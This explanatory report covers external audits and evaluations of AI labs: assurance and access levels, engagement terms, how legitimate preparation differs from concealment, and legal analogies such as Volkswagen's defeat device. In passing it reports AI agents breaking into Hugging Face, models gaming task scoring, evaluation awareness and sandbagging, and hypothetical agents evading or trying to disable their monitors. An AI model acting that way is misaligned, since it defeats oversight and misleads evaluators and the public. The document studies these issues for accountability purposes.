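# Preparing for External AI Audits and Evaluations Without Concealment

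## What an external audit of an AI lab involves

In an external audit of an AI lab (a company that develops advanced AI models), people who do not work for the lab check whether its claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet a stated standard. These evaluators, also called assessors or auditors, test the lab's models, read its internal records and interview its staff.

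The field is young and small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce are among the better known, and government institutes in Britain and the United States do similar work. There are no standard terms for how evaluators work with labs, and each engagement usually has its own contract, which the public rarely sees.

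Some evaluations don't require anyone's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's past assessments of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having no company involvement, and those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships. To evaluate an unreleased model or examine a lab's files, an evaluator depends on the lab to supply the model and the documents, and often a desk and a computer as well. The lab therefore prepares much of the evidence that the evaluator will use to judge it.

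### Evaluation, verification and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a 48-author proposal for how outsiders should scrutinise the leading labs, defines evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them. Typically, an evaluator gives a model a series of questions or scenarios and studies the responses. Verification checks whether one specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as the amount of computing power a lab reports having used to train a model. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The paper uses "frontier AI audit" to mean an audit that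 combines evaluation with verification and relies on secure access to non-public information.

Suppose a lab states that its new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. An audit would include evaluating the model, for example by giving it virology problems, and verifying the lab's claims, for example by checking its logs to confirm that it ran the tests it reported. The audit would probably also examine whether the managers who approved the release followed the company's own rules.

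*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, divides external assessments by purpose. The first purpose is to confirm the lab's own assessments. An evaluator may rerun the lab's tests, ask whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving, or trace the reasoning from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. The second is robustness, in which outsiders test the same claims with their own methods. The third is to provide specialists the lab does not employ. This is useful but does little to check the lab's claims. According to the Forum, developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which means the lab being assessed chooses both the timing and the depth.

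### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditors must rely on what the lab tells them. They also provide the cost estimates, to which they attach "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration | Access and methods | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
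|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; written statements from the lab; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed training runs; any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; samples of logs; decision records; reruns of some of the lab's own tests | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
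| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; authority to examine any system or decision; automated monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several colluding parties; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Signed reports from chips on the software they run; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

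An AAL-1 audit is a time-limited look at one system. The auditors might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That would be true even if the lab had a more capable version they never tested. Auditors at this level also run a high risk of what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about a whole from studying a part, such as treating a good result for one model as a good result for the company. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not consider this an audit.

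At AAL-2, auditors still read what the lab gives them, but they base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. They reproduce a sample of the lab's internal tests and check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. This is enough to expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Only the top level, AAL-4, drops the assumption of good faith altogether. Brundage and colleagues designed it to hold up against a well-resourced company that exploits every opportunity to cheat, a standard they borrowed from arms control treaty verification.

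In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as achievable, AAL-2 as likely to become feasible in the first half of that year, and AAL-4 as infeasible for the time being. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced AI companies. The audits that labs can undergo therefore depend a good deal on how honestly the labs prepare for them.

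### Degrees of access

How much an evaluator can learn depends first on how much access she has to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses a common three-part division of access.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. She might, for example, ask a version without safety training to plan a cyberattack and see how good the plan is. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals or some ability to modify the model. For example, an evaluator who can see log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each successive word or word fragment, can estimate how often a dangerous answer would occur without having to draw thousands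 of samples. White-box access is full access to the model's internal activity and training signals. With it, she can look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test, which its answers alone may not reveal. When they wrote their paper, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a lab's closed model.

Access to the model is only part of it, because the evaluator also needs information and time. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits the labs that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without settling what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues fill the gap with three access levels, each of which they match to a standard named in the Code:

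- Access Level 1 corresponds to "best practice". The evaluator gets black-box access, including earlier checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and variants without safeguards, together with basic information such as the list of safety measures. She has at least 20 business days. This might suit a minor update.
- Access Level 2 corresponds to "the state of the art". It adds grey-box methods, such as training the model further on the evaluator's own data, and a detailed description of how the lab ran its internal tests. They consider it suitable for a significant jump in capability, and already within the labs' reach.
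- Access Level 3 corresponds to "more innovative" practice. The evaluator has white-box access, the full internal test reports with transcripts, and more than 20 business days.

The matching is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that the Code leaves room for others. The access levels describe what the evaluator receives, whereas the AALs describe how far anyone should rely on her conclusion. Three days of white-box access, for example, would not provide much assurance. A lab also can't readily make up for a lack of one kind of access by providing another. An evaluator who can only query a model may miss a hidden backdoor, even if she has the complete training data.

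In practice, evaluators have had less time than the 20-day norm. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

### An engagement from start to finish

The terms of an engagement rarely become public in detail. One exception is the nonprofit Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (13 November 2026), which sets out the conditions for six weeks of work on OpenAI's premises from early December. Completed reviews by METR describe the later stages.

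The parties first agree on the scope of the evaluation, meaning the questions, systems and period it will cover. Transluce is to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). Setting the scope is the lab's first opportunity to decide what the evaluator will see, since she may never encounter anything outside it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of a parallel agreement with METR was narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

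Transluce will have access to a few models, at least one of them internal to OpenAI, along with raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and a selection of OpenAI's internal tests. It can request more during the audit, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. Transluce has committed to publishing what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

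The evaluators then test the model. They may use their own methods, as Transluce can to some extent, but the lab generally controls which version they receive and for how long. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to the Astra model before its release and narrowed its assessment to fit. NPR found from SecureBio's disclosure that it received four. When evaluators cannot check something themselves, the lab may offer a company attestation, a formal statement that it is true. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

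Auditors interview employees to learn what the documents leave out, especially how people make decisions in practice. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, however, OpenAI chooses which employees the evaluators may interview, as Mother Jones reported, and may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

The evaluators write a draft, and the lab reads it before anyone else does. METR prepared a private report for each lab that took part in the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions.

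Redaction review, the removal of confidential material before publication, often overlaps with this stage. The labs in METR's exercise approved which non-public information METR could disclose. OpenAI may request redactions from Transluce's report, and Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Redactions can greatly affect a published report. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its researchers to study how far AI was speeding up the company's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, quotes METR's notice that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's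 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

Transluce has editorial control of its report but may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board committee will receive the unredacted version. The lab may also have a say in when findings are published. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI drew up for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to fix findings before they become public.

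### Remote testing and hosted evaluation

Much outside testing of models has been remote, with the evaluator querying the model from her own office over a connection the lab provides. The lab decides which model answers, but she writes the tests on her own computers and keeps her own record of the replies. In a hosted evaluation, she works on the lab's premises or computers, so the lab also controls her working environment. For the Transluce pilot, OpenAI is to provide the devices, infrastructure and workspace, and pay for computing. An embedded evaluator works inside a lab in this way for weeks or months, with access to internal systems.

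If an evaluation runs on the lab's own servers, the lab can give evaluators access to the model's internals with less risk of theft, and can show them documents that it would not send by email. But the lab may also be able to watch the evaluators at work, so Brundage and colleagues want secure evaluation environments that protect both sides and prevent the lab from observing or influencing the tests.

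Another argument for working inside the lab is that remote testing tends to miss things. Outsiders have often seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while the lab is still using it internally, and too narrow, because much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had a stake in the conclusion. The first two points hold regardless, since querying a finished model can't show who reads the alerts when an internal system misbehaves. Working inside a lab does not guarantee deep access, however, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

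### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other admissions of misbehaving models followed, and OpenAI let three outside researchers on site for six days in all to investigate the break-in.

Anthropic then pledged to admit embedded evaluators with access similar to its employees', and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Within days Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner for this. On 29 September executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

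On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. Apollo was to place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's September pledge.

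## Where preparation ends and concealment begins

Legitimate preparation makes evidence easier to find, safer to handle or better explained, without misleading the evaluator. A lab might index its test reports, set up a secure computer for the evaluator, or write a note explaining which of several similarly named models its customers use. Concealment means hiding or altering a fact that matters to the evaluation, and also hiding having done so. These definitions and the four tests below are this report's own. They draw on research into companies that obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, and on financial auditing, which, as Brundage and colleagues point out, distinguishes sharply between error (an unintentional misstatement) and fraud (intentional deception).

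Most of the harm in withholding material comes from hiding that it is missing. An evaluator who is told that a lab has withheld an incident report can ask for it again or place less trust in her own conclusion. She has no reason to do either if the lab removes the report and renumbers the others.

### Four tests

- Ordinary use: is the thing the lab shows the thing it ordinarily uses?
- Materiality: would the hidden fact change the evaluator's conclusion?
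- Disclosure: did the lab tell the evaluator about the change or gap?
- Knowledge: did the lab know?

A lab is concealing something if and only if it knows a material fact and does not disclose it. A difference between the test and ordinary use makes concealment worse and is often the first sign of it, but concealment doesn't require one, and honest tests involve such differences too. For example, auditors sometimes test a version of a model without its guardrails. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends testing a model's capabilities with the strongest credible harness (the prompts, tools and software through which it carries out a task), which may differ from what an ordinary customer has. Neither practice misleads an evaluator who knows about it. But if an evaluator doesn't know that the lab will switch off a monitor after the test, testing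 it more thoroughly will make her more confident in a false conclusion.

A fact is material if knowing it would change what the evaluator concludes, how confident she is, or how widely she thinks the conclusion applies. For example, according to OpenAI, METR's raw results for GPT-5.4 implied that the model could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had gamed the scoring on some tasks, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A lab that knew of such gaming and kept quiet would have left the evaluator with the higher estimate.

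Whether a fact is material also depends on the claim being examined. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. When a claim is written down, both sides can check whether a fact bears on it. But a lab could make almost any awkward fact irrelevant by wording the claim narrowly, so materiality should be judged against the claim the lab will use the result to support, however the agreed scope is worded.

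Sometimes it is unclear whether a fact is important enough to mention to an auditor. Financial auditing has thresholds for materiality, but Brundage and colleagues find no consensus yet on how large a change to an AI system should require a new certification. A lab that decides alone that a fact is too small to mention also has a conflict of interest, so when in doubt it should mention the fact.

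A lab must disclose information early and clearly enough for the evaluator to act on it. A sentence in an appendix that arrives on the last afternoon does not count. The lab need not reveal what it is withholding, but it must say that it is withholding something and what kind of thing it is. For tests of a model, OpenAI's playbook has a usable list of what to state: the model, its reasoning setting, its available tools, the harness and the safeguards.

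It is hard to say what a company knows, because one employee may know that a monitor is off while the manager who briefs the evaluator does not. A workable rule is to treat the company as knowing whatever was known to anyone who prepared, approved or could have corrected the material the evaluator received. Deliberate ignorance should count as knowledge too. The sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, rejects the excuse that bankers before the 2008 crisis did not understand their own products, calling it at best "a willing suspension of disbelief". Knowingly staying silent is enough for concealment, though a plan to deceive makes it worse. A lab that discovers an innocent omission after the visit and says nothing is concealing it from then on.

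### Refusals, secrets and mistakes

When a lab refuses a request openly, the evaluator knows what she has not seen. The critic Sydney Von Arx complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's embedded evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. That may be a serious limit on their work, but it isn't concealment, because the evaluators know about it. An open refusal can still count against the lab. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification, as established auditing standards allow, and that the audit report describe exclusions and the reasons for them. A false reason can turn a refusal into concealment. If a lab says it cannot export a set of logs when it actually fears what they contain, the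 evaluator will record a technical gap when she should have suspected a problem.

A lab has good reason to keep some things confidential from nearly everyone, such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), customers' data and detailed security plans. Confidentiality justifies limiting who sees these things and how, but not letting the evaluator believe they don't exist. Arms inspectors have long worked under managed access, in which a host shields sensitive items but must still let inspectors determine what they came to check.

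Favourable emphasis is a different case because the evaluator has all the facts and the lab only puts the best ones first. OpenAI's November announcement cited the White House Accord but, as Mowshowitz observed, left out Sam Altman's stronger September pledge. Anyone could still look up that pledge. Selection becomes concealment when a lab hands over its five best test runs as if they were the only ones.

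An omission is careless when the lab did not know it was leaving something out. Such omissions are common because AI systems change often. An engineer may relax a filter or connect a new tool after the evaluator has finished her tests, and nobody may think to tell her that her results no longer describe the product. This can do as much harm as a deliberate omission, but the remedy is better record-keeping, and the evaluator has less reason to distrust everything else the lab gave her.

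A model can also mislead an evaluator without any help from the lab. Sandbagging is strategic underperformance in a test, and evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI describes an experiment in which Apollo Research suggested to GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly almost every time, but its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52 per cent of the samples, compared with none in the comparison condition. Apollo could see this because OpenAI had shared the reasoning. If the model had sandbagged, the deception would have been its own. But a lab would be practising concealment if it found such signs in its own tests and kept them from the evaluator, or if it trained its model to score low.

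### Creative compliance

The hardest cases involve true statements. McBarnet's study of tax avoidance, *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), describes four ways of responding to a law. People may comply willingly, comply under protest, or break it. Those with good lawyers can also use what she calls creative compliance, arranging their affairs to satisfy the words of the law while escaping its intended effect. When the British government proposed value added tax on household fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but kept them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax as a business, and sold the institutions hot water, which carried no tax.

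Creative compliance need not involve concealment, since nobody had to hide the boilers. The "orphan subsidiary", which household-name companies used in the 1980s, comes much closer to concealment. British company law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of B's board. A could therefore split the shares equally with its bank and let each side appoint half the directors, but give its own directors two votes each. A then controlled every decision at B, although B was not legally its subsidiary, and could place risky borrowing there without showing it to shareholders.

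McBarnet says one function of such schemes is "fraud insurance". If a court rejects the scheme, the company has lost a legal argument but has not necessarily committed fraud. A lab that words its answers carefully enough gets similar protection, because it can later point out that every sentence was true. Executives at the energy company Enron did commit fraud, but in McBarnet's judgment the company was already misleading the market effectively with legal devices, many of them standard business practice.

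More detailed rules don't solve the problem, because each definition gives people something new to work around. When Britain taxed payments in commodities traded on recognised exchanges, some employers switched to paying bonuses in fine wine. British regulators turned instead to broad principles and judged transactions by their substance over their legal form, and the Companies Act 1989 extended the definition of a subsidiary to cover control in practice. The four tests follow the same approach, because they depend on what the evaluator would have concluded and not on whether each statement was true. This makes them less predictable to apply, since a lab can check the accuracy of its own statements more easily than it can foresee what an evaluator will conclude from them.

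### Six hypothetical cases

Suppose that a lab is preparing for a two-week audit of the safeguards on its newest model. In a rehearsal, its staff find that the filter for questions about biological weapons fails in very long conversations. They repair it for every customer and don't mention the fault to the evaluator. The repair changes the system rather than the evidence about it. This is legitimate preparation if the evaluator is checking whether the filter works now, because she tests the same filter that customers have and the old fault would not change her answer. Not mentioning the fault becomes concealment if the audit also covers the months in which the filter was broken. She would then need to know about the fault, how long it lasted, and that it was found only in a rehearsal.

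Suppose the lab lowers the alarm threshold on its misuse monitor for the two weeks of the visit and assigns two more people to read the alerts, intending to undo both changes afterwards. This is concealment, and it also fails the ordinary-use test. McBarnet found a similar practice among banks, which would temporarily buy a client's liabilities to get them off the client's balance sheet "at a legally significant moment". Volkswagen automated the same idea in diesel cars whose emissions controls worked fully only during tests. It would not be concealment if the lab told the evaluator that the settings were temporary and gave her the usual ones, since she could then test both.

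The lab also has a script that deletes usage logs after 90 days. The day before the visit, it deletes some logs from the period under review, and nobody notices until the evaluator asks for them. If the lab then tells her what was deleted and shows her the schedule, this is a careless omission. It would be concealment if somebody had realised the evaluator would want those logs, could have paused the script, and let it run without telling her. The fact that the deletion was routine would not excuse this, and rules against obstruction may forbid knowingly letting the logs be deleted, whatever the lab discloses.

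A scope that excludes a known problem is harder to judge. Suppose a lab's staff know that an internal coding agent has repeatedly evaded its monitor, so they propose an audit of "models available to customers". The evaluator can read the scope, and everything they tell her within it is true, but she does not know why it is limited to those models. If the lab intends to cite the result as evidence that it controls its AI systems, the agent's behaviour is material and the lab has concealed it, much as the orphan subsidiary kept debts out of a parent's accounts. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for one version of this, in which auditors examine a company's most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere. The lab would not be concealing the problem if it told her, before she accepted the scope, that it was excluding internal agents and had an unresolved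 problem with one of them. She could then decline the work or state the exclusion prominently in her report.

If a company lawyer sits in on staff interviews, employees may say less. But the evaluator can see the lawyer and ask for a private conversation, and if the lab refuses, she can report that she never had one. The lawyer's presence may be unwise, but it is an open restriction, not concealment. It would become concealment if the lawyer had told employees beforehand to leave out an incident relevant to the audit. Listening in without the evaluator's knowledge would also be concealment, because she would mistake guarded answers for candid ones.

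Finally, the evaluator asks whether the model has ever tried to switch off its own monitoring. A manager replies that the lab has seen no such attempt by the release version. This is true, but he knows that a nearly identical checkpoint made eleven attempts the month before. His answer is concealment because he has used a true statement to stop her from looking further, even though nothing here differs from ordinary use and nobody has altered a record. It would not be concealment if she already had the earlier checkpoint's results. If neither he nor anyone who checked his answer had known about the eleven attempts, it would be a careless omission.

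### Audit-washing

A lab can pass all four tests and still leave the public with a false impression. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term audit-washing when inadequate audits, or audits without clear standards, give false assurance that a company complies with norms and laws. Unlike concealment, which misleads the evaluator, audit-washing misleads the people who rely on her work, and it can happen even when she has seen everything she asked for.

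One of its examples concerns Google, which had to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the period covered, and some of the cases suggested violations of federal wiretapping law. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, so a company can do well in one while breaking the law. The example therefore doesn't show that Google hid anything from its assessor.

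Facebook's civil rights audit, which the company commissioned in 2018, failed in a different way. The auditors were independent and their 89-page report was damning, but it covered only the United States, and nothing obliged the company to act on it. Apollo Research similarly worries that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators' findings carry no weight in decisions about AI development. Human rights groups also accused Facebook's executives of delaying and narrowing a separate assessment of the company's role in India. If the accusation is true, the executives' conduct was closer to concealment, depending on what they knew and told the assessors.

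An evaluator can also arrive too late to ask the important question of what a system is for. Tech Policy Press' *AI audits need a power test not just a fairness score* argues that if the institution has already decided this, an audit may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation.

The incentive for audit-washing grows as audits acquire legal value. Goodman and Trehu (2023), in *Algorithmic Auditing*, note that audits can become a condition of immunity from liability. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, writes that American law already reduces the liability of organisations that can show "effective" internal compliance structures, but finds little evidence that such structures deter prohibited conduct. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, think internal audits easily become "safety-washing".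 They consider external audits better, but only if the standards are credible, and they doubt that standards written by the industry can be.

### Are announced audits worthless?

If labs can prepare so much of what evaluators see, a sceptic may doubt that a scheduled audit is worth holding at all. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. A lab that knows when an audit will take place can prepare for it.
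2. It has strong reasons to use the time to look safer than it is.
3. The evaluator cannot tell what the lab has prepared from what it ordinarily does.
4. If she cannot tell, a favourable finding is no evidence of what the lab ordinarily does.
5. Announced audits are therefore worthless.

Advance notice does let a lab prepare, but only what it can change in the time available. It can rewrite a briefing in a day, but fabricating a year of decision records, incident reports and staff messages that all agree with one another is far harder. Evaluators who stay for months are also harder to fool, since the lab would have to keep up the pretence while doing its normal work. They may also be there when something goes wrong during development, as it did before the Hugging Face break-in, which Apollo Research argues no test of a final checkpoint could have caught. The sceptic can answer that a long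 stay helps only where evaluators are allowed to look, which the lab negotiates in advance. This is a good answer when the evaluators' scope is narrow.

The claim about motives leaves out that a lab can also use the time before an audit to make itself safer. Brundage and colleagues think the prospect of independent review may encourage companies to invest earlier in stronger safeguards. A lasting repair protects the public even if the evaluator never learns of the fault. Krawiec's findings give some support to doubts that such repairs last, though they concern companies' internal compliance structures, not outside audits of AI labs. An evaluator can find out whether a particular repair has lasted by returning later.

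Whether the auditor can see through the preparation depends on the audit's assurance level. At AAL-1, a competent deception would probably succeed. At AAL-2, the auditor can check whether the company has substituted a different model by comparing the tested model's statistical signature with that of the model customers use. For the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues add random sampling of logs, comparisons of a company's public and private documents, and rewards for whistleblowers. The sceptic is therefore right about the weakest audits and about long-running deceptions that AAL-2 would miss.

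The step from there to "no evidence" is the weakest in the argument. A favourable finding is worthless only if an unsafe lab is as likely to pass as a safe one. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe lab passes a surprise audit 80 per cent of the time, failing otherwise because of missing papers or absent staff, and that an unsafe lab passes 30 per cent of the time. With notice, the figures rise to 95 and 70 per cent. If an evaluator starts with even odds that the lab is safe, a pass raises the chance to 73 per cent after a surprise audit and 58 per cent after an announced one. Notice makes the pass much less informative, but the pass is still some evidence that the lab is safe. A failure lowers the chance to 22 per cent after a surprise audit and 14 per cent after an announced one, since a lab that fails despite time to prepare has fewer innocent explanations. Facebook's auditors reached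 their damning conclusions even though the company had commissioned the audit.

A narrower version of the argument is still true. When an evaluator relies mostly on what the lab tells her, a pass in an announced audit is weak evidence about a lab willing to deceive her.

Surprise audits have drawbacks too. To test an advanced model, an evaluator needs computing power, working tools, technical help and a secure way to view sensitive data, and a lab can't arrange all this in an hour. Surprise also doesn't help against a deception that the lab keeps up all year. The researcher Alex Mallen told NPR that test results may reveal little about a model's behaviour outside the specific settings of the test, and surprise doesn't solve that problem either. Brundage and colleagues reserve regular unannounced inspections for AAL-4, the level they thought infeasible. The two sides can get some of the benefit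 sooner by agreeing on the date of the visit but letting the evaluator wait until she arrives to choose which logs, decisions and employees to examine.

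## Legal duties to cooperate, and rules against obstruction

Whether a lab breaks the law by misleading an outside evaluator depends largely on who arranged the evaluation. If she works for a government agency, general laws against deceiving officials and destroying evidence apply, and some AI laws add fines. If the lab invited her under a private contract, as OpenAI invited Transluce and Apollo Research, she may have little protection beyond the contract. Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but the law protects them much better.

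### Financial audits, drug inspections and competition raids

After Enron collapsed, Congress directed the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to protect auditors from pressure and deception by their clients. The resulting Rule 13b2-2 applies to a company's officers and directors and to anyone acting under their direction. The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* states that they may not "coerce, manipulate, mislead, or fraudulently influence" the auditor of the company's financial statements. A person breaks the rule if they "knew or should have known" that their action could, if successful, make those statements materially misleading. A manager can therefore be liable for carelessness, even if the auditor is not deceived. This is stricter than the knowledge test in the previous section, which covers only what the lab knew or chose not to find out.

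The rule also covers half-truths. Deloitte's *Regulation 13b-2* reproduces a clause that bars an officer or director from omitting a material fact if the omission makes his statements to the auditor misleading. The manager in the last of the six hypothetical cases used a true statement about the release version to hide an earlier checkpoint's behaviour. A finance director who answered an auditor this way would risk breaking the rule. But the rule applies only to audits and reviews of financial statements and to filings with the SEC, so it does not cover a safety evaluation of an AI model, even at a listed company.

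Since 2012, US law has treated a factory's drugs as adulterated, even when nothing is wrong with them, if its owner or operator delays, denies, limits or refuses an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress extended this rule to medical devices in 2017. AgencyIQ's *FDA finalizes guidance extending inspection authority to medical devices* describes this as a choice between granting access and losing the right to sell the product.

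The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing* (2024) lists concrete behaviour that may obstruct an inspection. A company may be obstructing one if it leaves the investigator in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the documents or people she needs, stops all manufacturing while she is there, sends staff home and tells her that nothing is in production, or hands over unreasonably redacted records. Much depends on whether the company has a reasonable explanation. For instance, it may keep an investigator out of a sterile area until she has put on the required protective clothing. The guidance isn't binding, but a lab could apply the same distinction to its own security rules. It is reasonable to make an evaluator complete security training before she enters a server room if employees must do so too, but unreasonable to schedule that training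 for the last day of her visit.

In the European Union, competition inspectors can arrive unannounced, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. Under Article 23 of Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission can fine a company up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover for intentionally or negligently obstructing them. The offences include producing "incomplete" records, giving misleading answers and breaking a seal. A company can also be fined for failing to correct an employee's wrong answer within the time the Commission sets, but not for an honest mistake that it corrects in time.

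The Commission can fine a company for obstruction without showing what the obstruction hid. In 2008 it fined the energy company E.ON €38 million for a broken seal on a room where inspectors had left documents overnight. E.ON blamed the age of the seal, vibrations and a cleaning product, but the EU courts upheld the fine without proof that anyone had entered the room and removed documents. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee, after learning of the inspection, had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The Commission had already halved that fine because the company cooperated afterwards.

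### The Volkswagen case

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of a product that behaves differently under test. American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory by running a car on rollers through a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised this procedure from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

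Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions were to blame, and recalled cars for a supposed repair. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its diesel models for the next year without an explanation.

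US rules already classed such software as a "defeat device", a component that reduces the effectiveness of emissions controls in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. There are exceptions, such as when the device is needed to protect the engine from damage. When applying for approval, manufacturers must disclose features that alter the emissions controls. The law therefore does not require a car to behave identically in every setting, and regulators can judge the differences that manufacturers disclose.

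In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The obstruction charge concerned employees who had destroyed documents as the investigation approached. Obstruction was a separate crime from cheating on the emissions tests, and a company whose product met the standards could also commit it.

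The comparison with AI is limited because a language model may come to recognise tests without anyone designing it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers chose what their software would do. The closer parallel is a lab that trains a model to score low in dangerous-capability tests, or that switches on extra safeguards when it detects an evaluator's account. Neither the EU AI Act nor California's main AI safety law has an equivalent of the defeat-device rule that would specifically ban this, so a regulator would have to treat it as a false statement or as a breach of a more general duty.

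### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

AI laws differ widely in whom they oblige a lab to admit and what a false answer can cost. The main instruments include:

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Access for outsiders | Maximum penalty for false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91, 92 and 101 | Enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission can demand documents and access to a model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
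| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; open to labs since 2025 | Signatories admit outside evaluators, with exceptions | None of its own |
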